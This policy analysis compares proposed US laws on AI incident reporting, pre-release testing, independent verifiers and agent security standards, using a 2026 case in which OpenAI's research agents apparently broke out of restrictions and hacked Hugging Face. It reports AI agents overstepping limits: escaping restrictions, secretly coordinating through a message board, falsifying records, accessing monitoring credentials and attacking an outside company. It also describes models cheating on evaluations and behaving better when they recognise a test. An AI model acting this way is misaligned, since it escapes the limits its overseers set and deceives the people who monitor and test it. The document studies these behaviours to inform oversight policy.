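The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to write a rule giving companies 15 days to report a covered incident. The House draft does not list what a report must contain. It also exempts minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company might face no penalty for a slightly late report.

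The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has the shortest general deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July defines such an incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or deception by a model against its developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of these four kinds of incident require no harm. Every developer of a frontier model would have to report, whatever its revenue. The sponsors' June draft covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

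Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the fourth bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, on 2 June. It would add a reporting clause to the contracts of companies that develop or provide frontier models for the Department of Defense. The companies would have 72 hours to report theft of model weights, foreign espionage, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report security flaws and "materially concerning model behavior", which includes "unauthorized autonomous action". The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services committees.

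The reporting clause in S. 4656 covers any model that the contractor develops or trains, whether or not the military uses it. OpenAI, for example, has held a Defense Department contract since 2025. If that contract involved a model that the Secretary designates as frontier, OpenAI would have to tell the department even about an experimental model that it never meant to supply to anyone.

| Bill | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
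|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 | Seven kinds of activity, including attempts to evade oversight, dangerous capabilities and near misses | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes it occurred; less for imminent or ongoing serious harm | Secretary of Commerce | Exempt from public-records laws; strict limits on use against the developer | $2 million a day |
| H.R. 9917 | Covered incident outside testing | 15 days after the company becomes aware | Secretary of Homeland Security | Exempt from public-records laws | $2 million a day |
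| H.R. 9925 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours, to law enforcement, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | Confidential channel; only staff with a need to know have access | $1 million per violation per day |
| S. 4656 | Security breach, serious flaw or concerning model behaviour | 72 hours or 7 days after discovery, depending on the type | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Department of Defense | The department would write procedures to protect reports | None in the reporting section |

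### When would OpenAI have had to report?

The answer depends on when OpenAI is considered to have known. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, but its technical report shows that staff had already seen agents break out of their restrictions in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. On 5 July, responders investigating why the internal service that the agents used as a message board had failed found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands.

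The table below shows the deadline that each clock would have produced, assuming that the bill in question covered the event.

| What OpenAI's staff learned | 72 hours (H.R. 9925) | 7 days (H.R. 9477, and S. 4656 for model behaviour) | 15 days (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June: agents in a hacking test are scanning the research network | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
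| 5 July: somebody has taken administrator-level control of an internal service | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: the agents broke into Hugging Face | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August |

If the reporting periods started on 20 July, every deadline would fall after OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. Starting them in late May would have given the government a report a month before the break-in, even under the longest deadline.

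The May date fits H.R. 9477 best. The bill's first category covers attempts to gain unauthorised access, so it does not matter that the agents had done no damage. The managers' failure to see the importance of the message board would not be much of an excuse either, because an event can fall into this category without anyone judging it important, and the team that saw it knew the relevant facts. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

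The bill excludes behaviour in tests only if an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of the test's own targets, but the agents hacked the company that was testing them. The May events came largely from training runs, which an exclusion for evaluations does little to cover.

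It is less certain that the other bills would have covered the early signs. The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline is hard to evade because it runs from when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", even if nobody draws the conclusion. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued in May that agents leaving notes for one another were still under its control. H.R. 9917 excludes structured testing, so it might not have covered the events of 27 June and 5 July. The test in S. 4656 is whether a reasonable person would think the behaviour likely to be material, and by 5 July a reasonable person surely would have.

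H.R. 9477 gives Commerce no power to stop a test, so it is less clear what a report in June would have achieved. The legal duty to report within seven days would probably have had its main effect inside OpenAI, by bringing the message board to the attention of lawyers and senior managers. As it was, OpenAI reported the flaw in the service to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests the next day.

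### Too many reports, and the same report several times

A reporting threshold low enough to cover a note on a message board will also cover many other events. Models in training often find ways to earn a reward that their developers did not intend, and OpenAI calls combating this "a constant effort" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On a literal reading, H.R. 9477 would require a report within seven days whenever a model got round a safeguard to earn such a reward. Several of the bill's categories concern what a model can do, so a good score on a hacking test could be reportable even if nothing went wrong. Commerce must try to minimise "undue reporting burden", but the bill does not expressly let it remove kinds of activity from the list, only add them.

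An official who receives hundreds of reports of minor cheating may well overlook the one that matters, as OpenAI's staff did. S. 4656 partly addresses this by exempting contractors from reporting behaviour they have already disclosed. The FRONTIER Act also partly addresses it by having large developers send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. H.R. 9477 would be more workable if it allowed a periodic summary of minor attempts and reserved the seven-day report for cases where a model got past a control.

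If all four bills became law, a company could have to report the same break-in to Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense, with two different deadlines at Commerce. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that Moran is attached to both the seven-day and the 15-day bills. H.R. 9477 would require Commerce to minimise duplication, and S. 4656 would require contractors to state whether they have told another agency, but neither bill would let one report satisfy every requirement.

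California also requires reports under SB 53, in force since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. The law's definition of loss of control requires death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not meet it. Its category for deception might apply because some agents falsified records, but only if that deception was aimed at OpenAI's controls and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. California keeps these reports out of its public-records system, so a filing by OpenAI would not necessarily have become public.

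New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the events of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would override some state rules on catastrophic risk, which could reduce duplication but would also limit the states' powers.

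Congress already passed a general reporting law for cyberattacks in 2022. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act gives companies in sectors such as energy, water and information technology 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Companies have no duty to report under the act until a final rule from CISA takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

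Even with a rule in place, the 2022 act would only partly cover the Hugging Face case, because it puts the duty to report on the company that is attacked. Hugging Face might have had to report, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI would have had to report only as a victim of its own agents, which were able to read 956 stored secrets in its internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

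The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would make reporting voluntary. NIST would work with CISA on common definitions, a reporting framework and a national database of AI flaws. This would address OpenAI's complaint that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing incidents like the one on DseWiki, but companies could still choose not to disclose them.

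### Leaks and self-incrimination

An incident report detailed enough to be useful could also help an attacker. Reports under H.R. 9477 would include the method of attack, the vulnerability and the safeguard that failed, and a developer might have to send these details before the software's maker has fixed the flaw. H.R. 9477 and H.R. 9917 would exempt reports from public-records laws, so competitors and journalists could not obtain them by request. Hackers could still steal the reports, or careless officials leak them, and the risk grows with the number of copies. S. 4656 would send each report to at least six offices besides the one that first receives it, and the FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general opt in to receive reports. Letting developers leave the technical details of an unpatched flaw out of the first report, and send them later through a more restricted channel, would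 reduce the risk without delaying the warning.

Companies also fear that their reports will be used as evidence against them. The Fifth Amendment's right against self-incrimination does not protect corporations, so any protection has to come from the bill. Under H.R. 9477, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, or obtain it through the pretrial exchange of evidence. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, although they could still respond to a danger and punish a failure to report. The 2022 cyber reporting act has similar protections.

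An official who learned of serious negligence from a report would have to prove it from other sources. The bill protects only the report and material that the developer created solely to prepare it. A court could still order OpenAI to produce the agents' transcripts and the server logs, because they already existed. The protection covers only the developer, so the report could be used against an engineer, or against another company that put the agent to work.

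The reporting clauses of H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act have no comparable limit. A report under H.R. 9917 could lead to an emergency order against the company's model, and a state attorney general who receives reports under the FRONTIER Act could sue over violations of that act's transparency and reporting rules. If a company were unsure whether it had to report an incident, its lawyers would have a reason to conclude that it didn't. Moran's approach seems better for a law meant to give early warning, provided that victims can still sue on other evidence.

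### Incidents that the developer misses

All four reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face about the break-in on 20 July, the day it worked out what had happened. If so, the delay came before OpenAI knew, and even a 24-hour deadline would have changed nothing, although the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives the impression that the company withheld the news.

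Other developers have missed incidents for longer. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed from April until late July. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. A reporting duty alone may lead companies to miss more incidents, since a company that does not look for them has nothing to report. The agents may also interfere with monitoring. The secrets that OpenAI's agents could read included credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

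The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring developers to look for incidents. Large developers would have to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, follow that plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. The act would also let members of the public report incidents through the same confidential channel as developers. Had it been law, Hugging Face could have used that channel on 16 July, as could the researchers who found the agents on DseWiki. However, the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports.

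None of the four reporting clauses requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI did so promptly, but a company that feared a lawsuit might not, and the confidentiality rules would make it harder for the victim to find out another way. H.R. 9477 would let the government use a report to prevent harm, which presumably includes warning the victim, but a duty to warn would be more reliable.

In November 2026, members of both parties also proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents after they come to light (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The United States had a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. It published detailed studies of major breaches but could not compel companies to hand over evidence. The power to compel evidence would be particularly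 valuable in AI cases, because a board that depended on a company's goodwill would face the same limits as METR did in its review.

### Telling other developers

Reports that the federal government keeps confidential do not help other companies that may have the same problem. Anthropic's discovery of its own incidents shows how much one developer can learn from another's disclosure. Developers could share such information directly, but antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, worries their lawyers. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries as a central reason for not working together more.

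The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is meant to remove this obstacle. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsor it as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, sponsor the companion bill, H.R. 9914. Both bills went to the Judiciary committees in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026) and *H.R. 9914* (2026).

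The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk, and they could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce such a risk. For the second kind, they would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The definition of a security risk includes AI that substantially reduces its developer's ability to monitor or contain it, in testing or in use, so it fits the Hugging Face agents well.

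Latta had offered an earlier version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covered exchanges of information about strategies for delay. The July bill also covers agreements to delay, which are far more sensitive. An agreement among the leading developers to hold back their next models might prevent a disaster, but it might also protect them from a smaller competitor about to catch up.

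The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies share information on cyber threats without antitrust liability, though ArcaMax reports that political objections to CISA have held up its long-term renewal. The act probably covers details of the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited. It is less clear whether it covers warnings about the agents' behaviour, such as their tendency to build message boards when they face an impossible task, so the new bill's exemption would add most for warnings of that kind.

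The exemption might not reassure cautious lawyers, because it is a defence that a company would have to prove in court. The company would have to show that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Safety and commercial advantage are hard to separate when competitors exchange information. The Attorney General could still obtain an injunction by showing that the cooperation was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The defence should be easy to establish for a plain warning about a dangerous behaviour. A joint delay would be much riskier, even after the companies had notified the Justice Department, because the bill does not treat the department's silence as approval.

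## Would models have to be tested before release?

Incident reports reach the government only after something has gone wrong, but several proposals would have someone examine models earlier. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would put the most advanced models through a federal testing programme but sets no pass mark, so a company that took part could release a model that did badly. Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), licensed outside bodies would assess the largest developers at least every six months, whether or not they were about to release a model. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November 2026, would require developers to have safety frameworks and would add an outside check.

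### Tests by the Department of Energy

The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 gives the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a system above the bill's computing threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over:

- the system's code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- details of its architecture and training

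The department would then run classified tests of how likely the system is to cause an adverse incident. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Their jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) would have to be at least as strong as those the department expects in the real world. Where feasible, independent outsiders would do some of the assessments. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

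A developer that refused to take part or withheld what the department asked for could not release the system. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill would require developers to participate in the testing programme, but not to pass a test or even finish one before release. It does not define "participate" or set a deadline for the department's report. A developer could argue that it had complied once it had enrolled and handed over the model's weights, and release the model the next day. The department could respond that participating means completing the test. The developer's reading seems to fit the bill better, because the programme's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later rules. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment. The programme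 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Collecting the weights of every leading model in one department would make it a tempting target for spies. The bill makes the testing classified but sets no rules for protecting copies of the weights. But the Secretary would not have to ask for the weights, and could reduce the danger by testing models on the developers' machines.

### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

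The House record lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would sort developers into tiers by size, and developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, before or at release |
| Large | Publish a safety framework and follow it; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
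| Very large | Retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

The auditor would check each year whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a company that followed a weak framework could get a clean audit. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself is good enough, and would also assess the company's governance, its monitoring and what it has done about the risks it found. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

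Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July, an IVO would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the opinion to the department and publish a redacted copy of the report. If an IVO later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a supplement. The department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

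The IVO would judge a developer's precautions adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion. On a simple calculation, it would meet the standard if its developer could show $2 billion in expected benefits. Many people would think a 1% chance of such a disaster far too high. The bill does not explain whose benefits count, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

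An unfavourable report would not block a release. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to retain an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports, but would not generally require them to adopt its recommendations. The department's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

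The system would also take time to start. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after it licenses the first one with room for a client. Even if the department issued that licence the day it finished the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months after enactment before hiring an IVO. The first report might take another six months.

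### Company frameworks and the SAFE AI Act

Developers in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would largely test their own models. They would choose their own risk thresholds and decide whether a model exceeded them and whether to release it. Their frameworks would have to explain how they use third parties to assess risk, but no IVO would judge the result. The bill would make those frameworks enforceable, because a large developer must "comply with" what it has published. That gives a company a reason to promise little, which is why the department's minimum requirements matter. Developers in the lowest tier would not need a framework. The release report covers risk assessments made under a framework, so a small developer could apparently publish a report without any.

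The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the bill on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Outsiders would also check companies' work. Maloy spoke of "an outside set of eyes", and Jacobs objected that companies now "write their own rules". The announcement does not identify the outside checkers or explain whether they could hold up a release.

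Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text, so the details may change before they introduce a bill. An unrelated Senate bill, S. 5057, is also called the SAFE AI Act. Its full title is the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (American Institute of Physics, 2026), and it would stop federal agencies from using certain AI models.

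### Voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409

The federal government already tests some models before release, with the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with major developers that cover cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine traces this arrangement to the Biden administration.

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second route to testing and gave several agencies 60 days to design it. Under the order, the government measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days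 before releasing it to "other trusted partners", some of whom the two sides choose together. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit.

The White House has since announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but is not publishing it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Outsiders therefore can't judge how hard the tests are. On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House document that called for "layers of controls and audits" at their companies. Trump described it as "morally binding", Roll Call reported, which suggests that it can't be enforced.

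The order's tests measure capability (what a model can do when asked), but the Hugging Face break-in was mainly a failure of propensity (what a model tends to do without being asked). OpenAI was already measuring its models' hacking ability when they broke out. A government test of the same ability would have confirmed that they were good at hacking, but it might not have shown that they would attack a company outside the test.

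### Checks during development

A release test would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage, so that model would not have had a release test. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but it might well have passed, because a tester using the public ChatGPT's set-up would probably have seen little wrong.

Companies also use their best models internally before selling them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that built them. Internal use is now a large part of how these companies operate. According to a figure cited by Hobbhahn (2026) in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

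Hobbhahn asked senators on 30 September to require "embedded" evaluations during development and internal use. An embedded evaluator has roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this partly because many risks depend on a company's controls as much as on the model. For example, someone who tested only the finished model could not have discovered that OpenAI's monitors were off. Hobbhahn also wanted companies to preserve their agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

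Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect reasoning about it.

OpenAI could not have supported the last claim for its July tests, because its monitors were off. A legal requirement would bring Apollo work, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. That is a reason to examine the details of the proposal closely, but the July incident supports the proposal's main point.

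In September, the leading companies promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. A company can also withdraw voluntary access if the findings embarrass it. On 16 September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before release.

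The proposals differ in how far they would meet that request.

| Proposal | When outsiders would first look | Internal use | OpenAI's research model in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Potentially from the start of training, if the department asks | The duty to take part applies, but the ban covers only release outside the company | Covered only if OpenAI meant it for commerce |
| FRONTIER Act | During the IVO's continuing assessment | Covered | Probably covered |
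| SAFE AI Act | Before "wide use", in Maloy's words | Not addressed in the announcement | Unclear |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, if the developer volunteers | Not covered | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest on internal use. Developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and the IVO's duties would extend to catastrophic risks from that use. The bill does not define internal use, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's "development", so a developer would have only a weak argument that test runs are not covered. Had the bill been in force in the spring of 2026, an IVO at OpenAI could have asked which runs the monitors covered.

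An IVO might still have missed the problem. About two months passed between the agents' first note and the attack, so the whole episode could have fallen between two reports. The IVO would also have been looking for catastrophic risks, and may not have thought a message board for cheating in tests was worth investigating.

### What evaluations have found so far

METR tried something close to an embedded evaluation in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wanted to know whether a company's own coding agents could create a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to a Meetup notice for a talk by one of its researchers, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a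 small rogue deployment, but could not hide it from people indefinitely.

Events at OpenAI soon afterwards support this, since staff noticed the agents' messages within weeks. But managers missed the importance of the messages, so an evaluator also has to ask how a company responds to warnings.

Testing can reveal a lot about how models behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 evaluations of seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models practise hacking. It recorded 19 actions it had not authorised, across 10 runs, according to the software firm SoftwareSeni. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If each evaluation was a single run, about one run in 12 included at least one unauthorised action.

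These numbers show that the behaviour is not confined to one company's models or one careless test. They are a poor basis for ranking the models, because one model may have had many more runs than another and a single run can produce several actions. They also come from hacking exercises, so a regulator can't use them to estimate how often the same models would overstep while booking hotels or writing software.

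Some critics doubt that such exercises reveal anything about the model's character. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said one critic, who told Scientific American that the people who set up the tests should get more attention. It is fair to warn against reading too much into a model's success at an assigned target, but the objection is less convincing when the tester counts only actions that went beyond the assignment, as the UK institute did.

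Test scores can also mislead because agents cheat. The podcaster Robert Wiblin quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". If the tester misses the cheating, the model looks more capable than it is. A law that relied on scores alone would reward cheating, so evaluators need the transcripts as well.

### Delay and government capacity

Republican opponents of new rules worry most that delays would help China. "What we don't want to do is fall behind China," Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said at the September hearing. Concerns about regulation led Trump to back away from signing even the voluntary order in May, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

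The objection has some merit against S. 2938, because a department that read "participate" strictly could delay a release until its tests were finished. Congress could fix this by setting a time limit, with the 30 days in Trump's order as an obvious model. The objection is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because its assessments would happen on a fixed schedule and would not delay a release. A developer would only have to publish its report by release day.

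It is unclear whether the government could do the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of a framework OpenAI proposed in June, raises the concern that a release check binds companies only as far as CAISI can keep up. S. 2938 would make testing harder by assigning it to the Department of Energy, because much of the government's expertise in testing frontier models is at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. The bill also provides no money, and classified work requires staff with security clearances.

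The models also change quickly. Hobbhahn reports that when researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. The government would have learned little about the second version of Claude from a test designed for the first. Ninety days is a short time to build a testing programme that could keep up with the companies, although S. 2938 would cover only a few very large models, and the department could borrow testers from CAISI or use outside assessors.

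### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of the capacity problem by relying on private bodies, but a developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. The IVO would then have a reason to go easy on a large client to keep its business. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that "no arrangement of private assurers" can replace the government's authority.

The bill has several safeguards against conflicts of interest. For the yearly audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. IVOs would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not quietly negotiate over a draft. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned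 out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report to Congress each year on the IVOs' independence.

Victims could do little to hold an IVO to account. The bill gives it immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic risks that come true, except where its wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. The immunity is presumably there because few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but it would protect an IVO most where its error did the most damage.

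Strict independence rules could also exclude the people who know how to do the job, since most people with experience of frontier models have worked for a developer or alongside one. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, relays hearsay about draft conditions that might keep out METR and Apollo, such as a requirement that IVOs be for-profit companies and a waiting period before they could hire former employees of AI developers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains neither condition, but it leaves the details to the Commerce Department, which could face the same choice between independence and expertise. It would probably be better to let the department assign an IVO to each developer and collect the fee itself. That would weaken the commercial tie between IVOs and developers without shrinking an already small pool of experts.

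### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Sometimes the suspicion appears in its chain of thought and an evaluator can discount the result, but it can also affect the model's behaviour without appearing there. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access.

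Part of the remedy is "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. They can then alter those calculations while the model runs, a technique called steering. If they suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and its behaviour gets worse, it probably behaved well earlier because it recognised the test. Apollo cites the evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example of steering.

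S. 2938 would let the department demand a model's weights. It also calls for blind evaluations, but does not explain who would be blind to what. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO access to systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for its work. Developers could impose security rules on that access, and some would surely resist letting outsiders handle the weights. The IVO would have to disclose any important limit in its report, so the public would at least know how deep the examination went. Trump's order promises the government "access" to a model without specifying whether this includes its weights.

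Evaluators who watch a model's everyday work inside the company depend less on staged tests. A model that suspects any task might be a test may not behave well all the time, even though it would seem to have a reason to. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real company even though it believed it was in a simulation.

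## What security rules would apply to organisations that use agents?

Two bills deal with agents in everyday use, where testing a model before release does little for a company that cannot tell what its agent is doing on its network. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Gottheimer and Lawler, would have NIST write security standards for organisations that run agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and companies bidding for federal contracts would probably have to follow them. Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would set binding rules for agents that shop, bank or post online for consumers. Both bills would do more to control authorised agents than to stop those used by attackers.

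### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The sponsors say that organisations often do not know which agents are on their systems. Congressman Gottheimer's office explains that an employee may switch one on, or a supplier may build one into software the organisation already uses. NIST would have a year from enactment to publish its standards, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). The standards would cover how to list agents, verify who built and runs them, monitor and log what they do, cut off their access, and evaluate their security and reliability.

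The sponsors leave the technical details to NIST, but each of these controls has a familiar form in computer security. Suppose a company that repairs aircraft for the Air Force uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, checks them against the company's purchase orders and instructs the bank to pay. It can pay up to $10,000 without a person's approval.

### Finding and listing agents

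The bill calls for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", so a spreadsheet updated once a year would not be enough. The entry for the invoice agent might list its vendor, the model it runs on, the employee responsible for it, the systems it can reach and its $10,000 limit. Because other software can read the entry, the payment system could check the limit before accepting an instruction. If the vendor replaced the model overnight, the entry would have to change too.

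An agent that an employee connected to the company mailbox without telling anyone is harder to find than one the company bought openly. Security software can look for network traffic to AI companies, access keys that nobody can explain, and accounts that work faster than a person could. Infoblox, a company that supports the bill, favours finding agents through the domain name system, which translates names such as a website's into network addresses. An agent normally has to look up an address there before it calls a model over the internet, and a company can record the lookup.

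These methods can miss some agents. An agent running on an open-weight model on an employee's laptop may never contact an AI company, and one that works through the employee's own browser can look much like the employee. The standards would also have to specify what to count, since one program may start hundreds of short-lived agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and a list of that length would be useful only if it showed which program started each agent and for what purpose.

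### Proving who built and runs an agent

Gottheimer's office wants organisations to verify an agent's origin by something better than "a vendor's word". The usual method is a digital signature. The vendor signs its software with a key it keeps private, and anyone can check the signature with a mathematically linked key that the vendor publishes. If someone alters the software after the vendor signs it, the check fails.

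The repair company would also need to know which agent is acting. It could issue the invoice agent its own private key and matching public key. When the agent requests a payment, the payment system sends it a random number, the agent's software signs the number with the private key, and the payment system checks the signature with the public key. An impostor without the private key cannot produce the signature, and cannot reuse an earlier one because the number changes each time. The company should keep the private key in a separate service that the AI model cannot read, or an attacker might trick the model into revealing it.

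A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved the request. It does not show that the agent understood its instructions or that the vendor is honest, since a fraudster can set up a company and sign software in its name. Someone must also vouch that a public key belongs to the company that claims it. Certificate authorities do this for websites, and NIST would have to decide whether agents need something similar.

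Several American banks have said they cannot tell whether an agent that enters an account is rogue or working for the customer. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised these concerns in a November letter to the Director of National Intelligence (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). A shared method of identification would help banks recognise customers' agents, if those agents used it.

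### Monitoring agents and keeping logs

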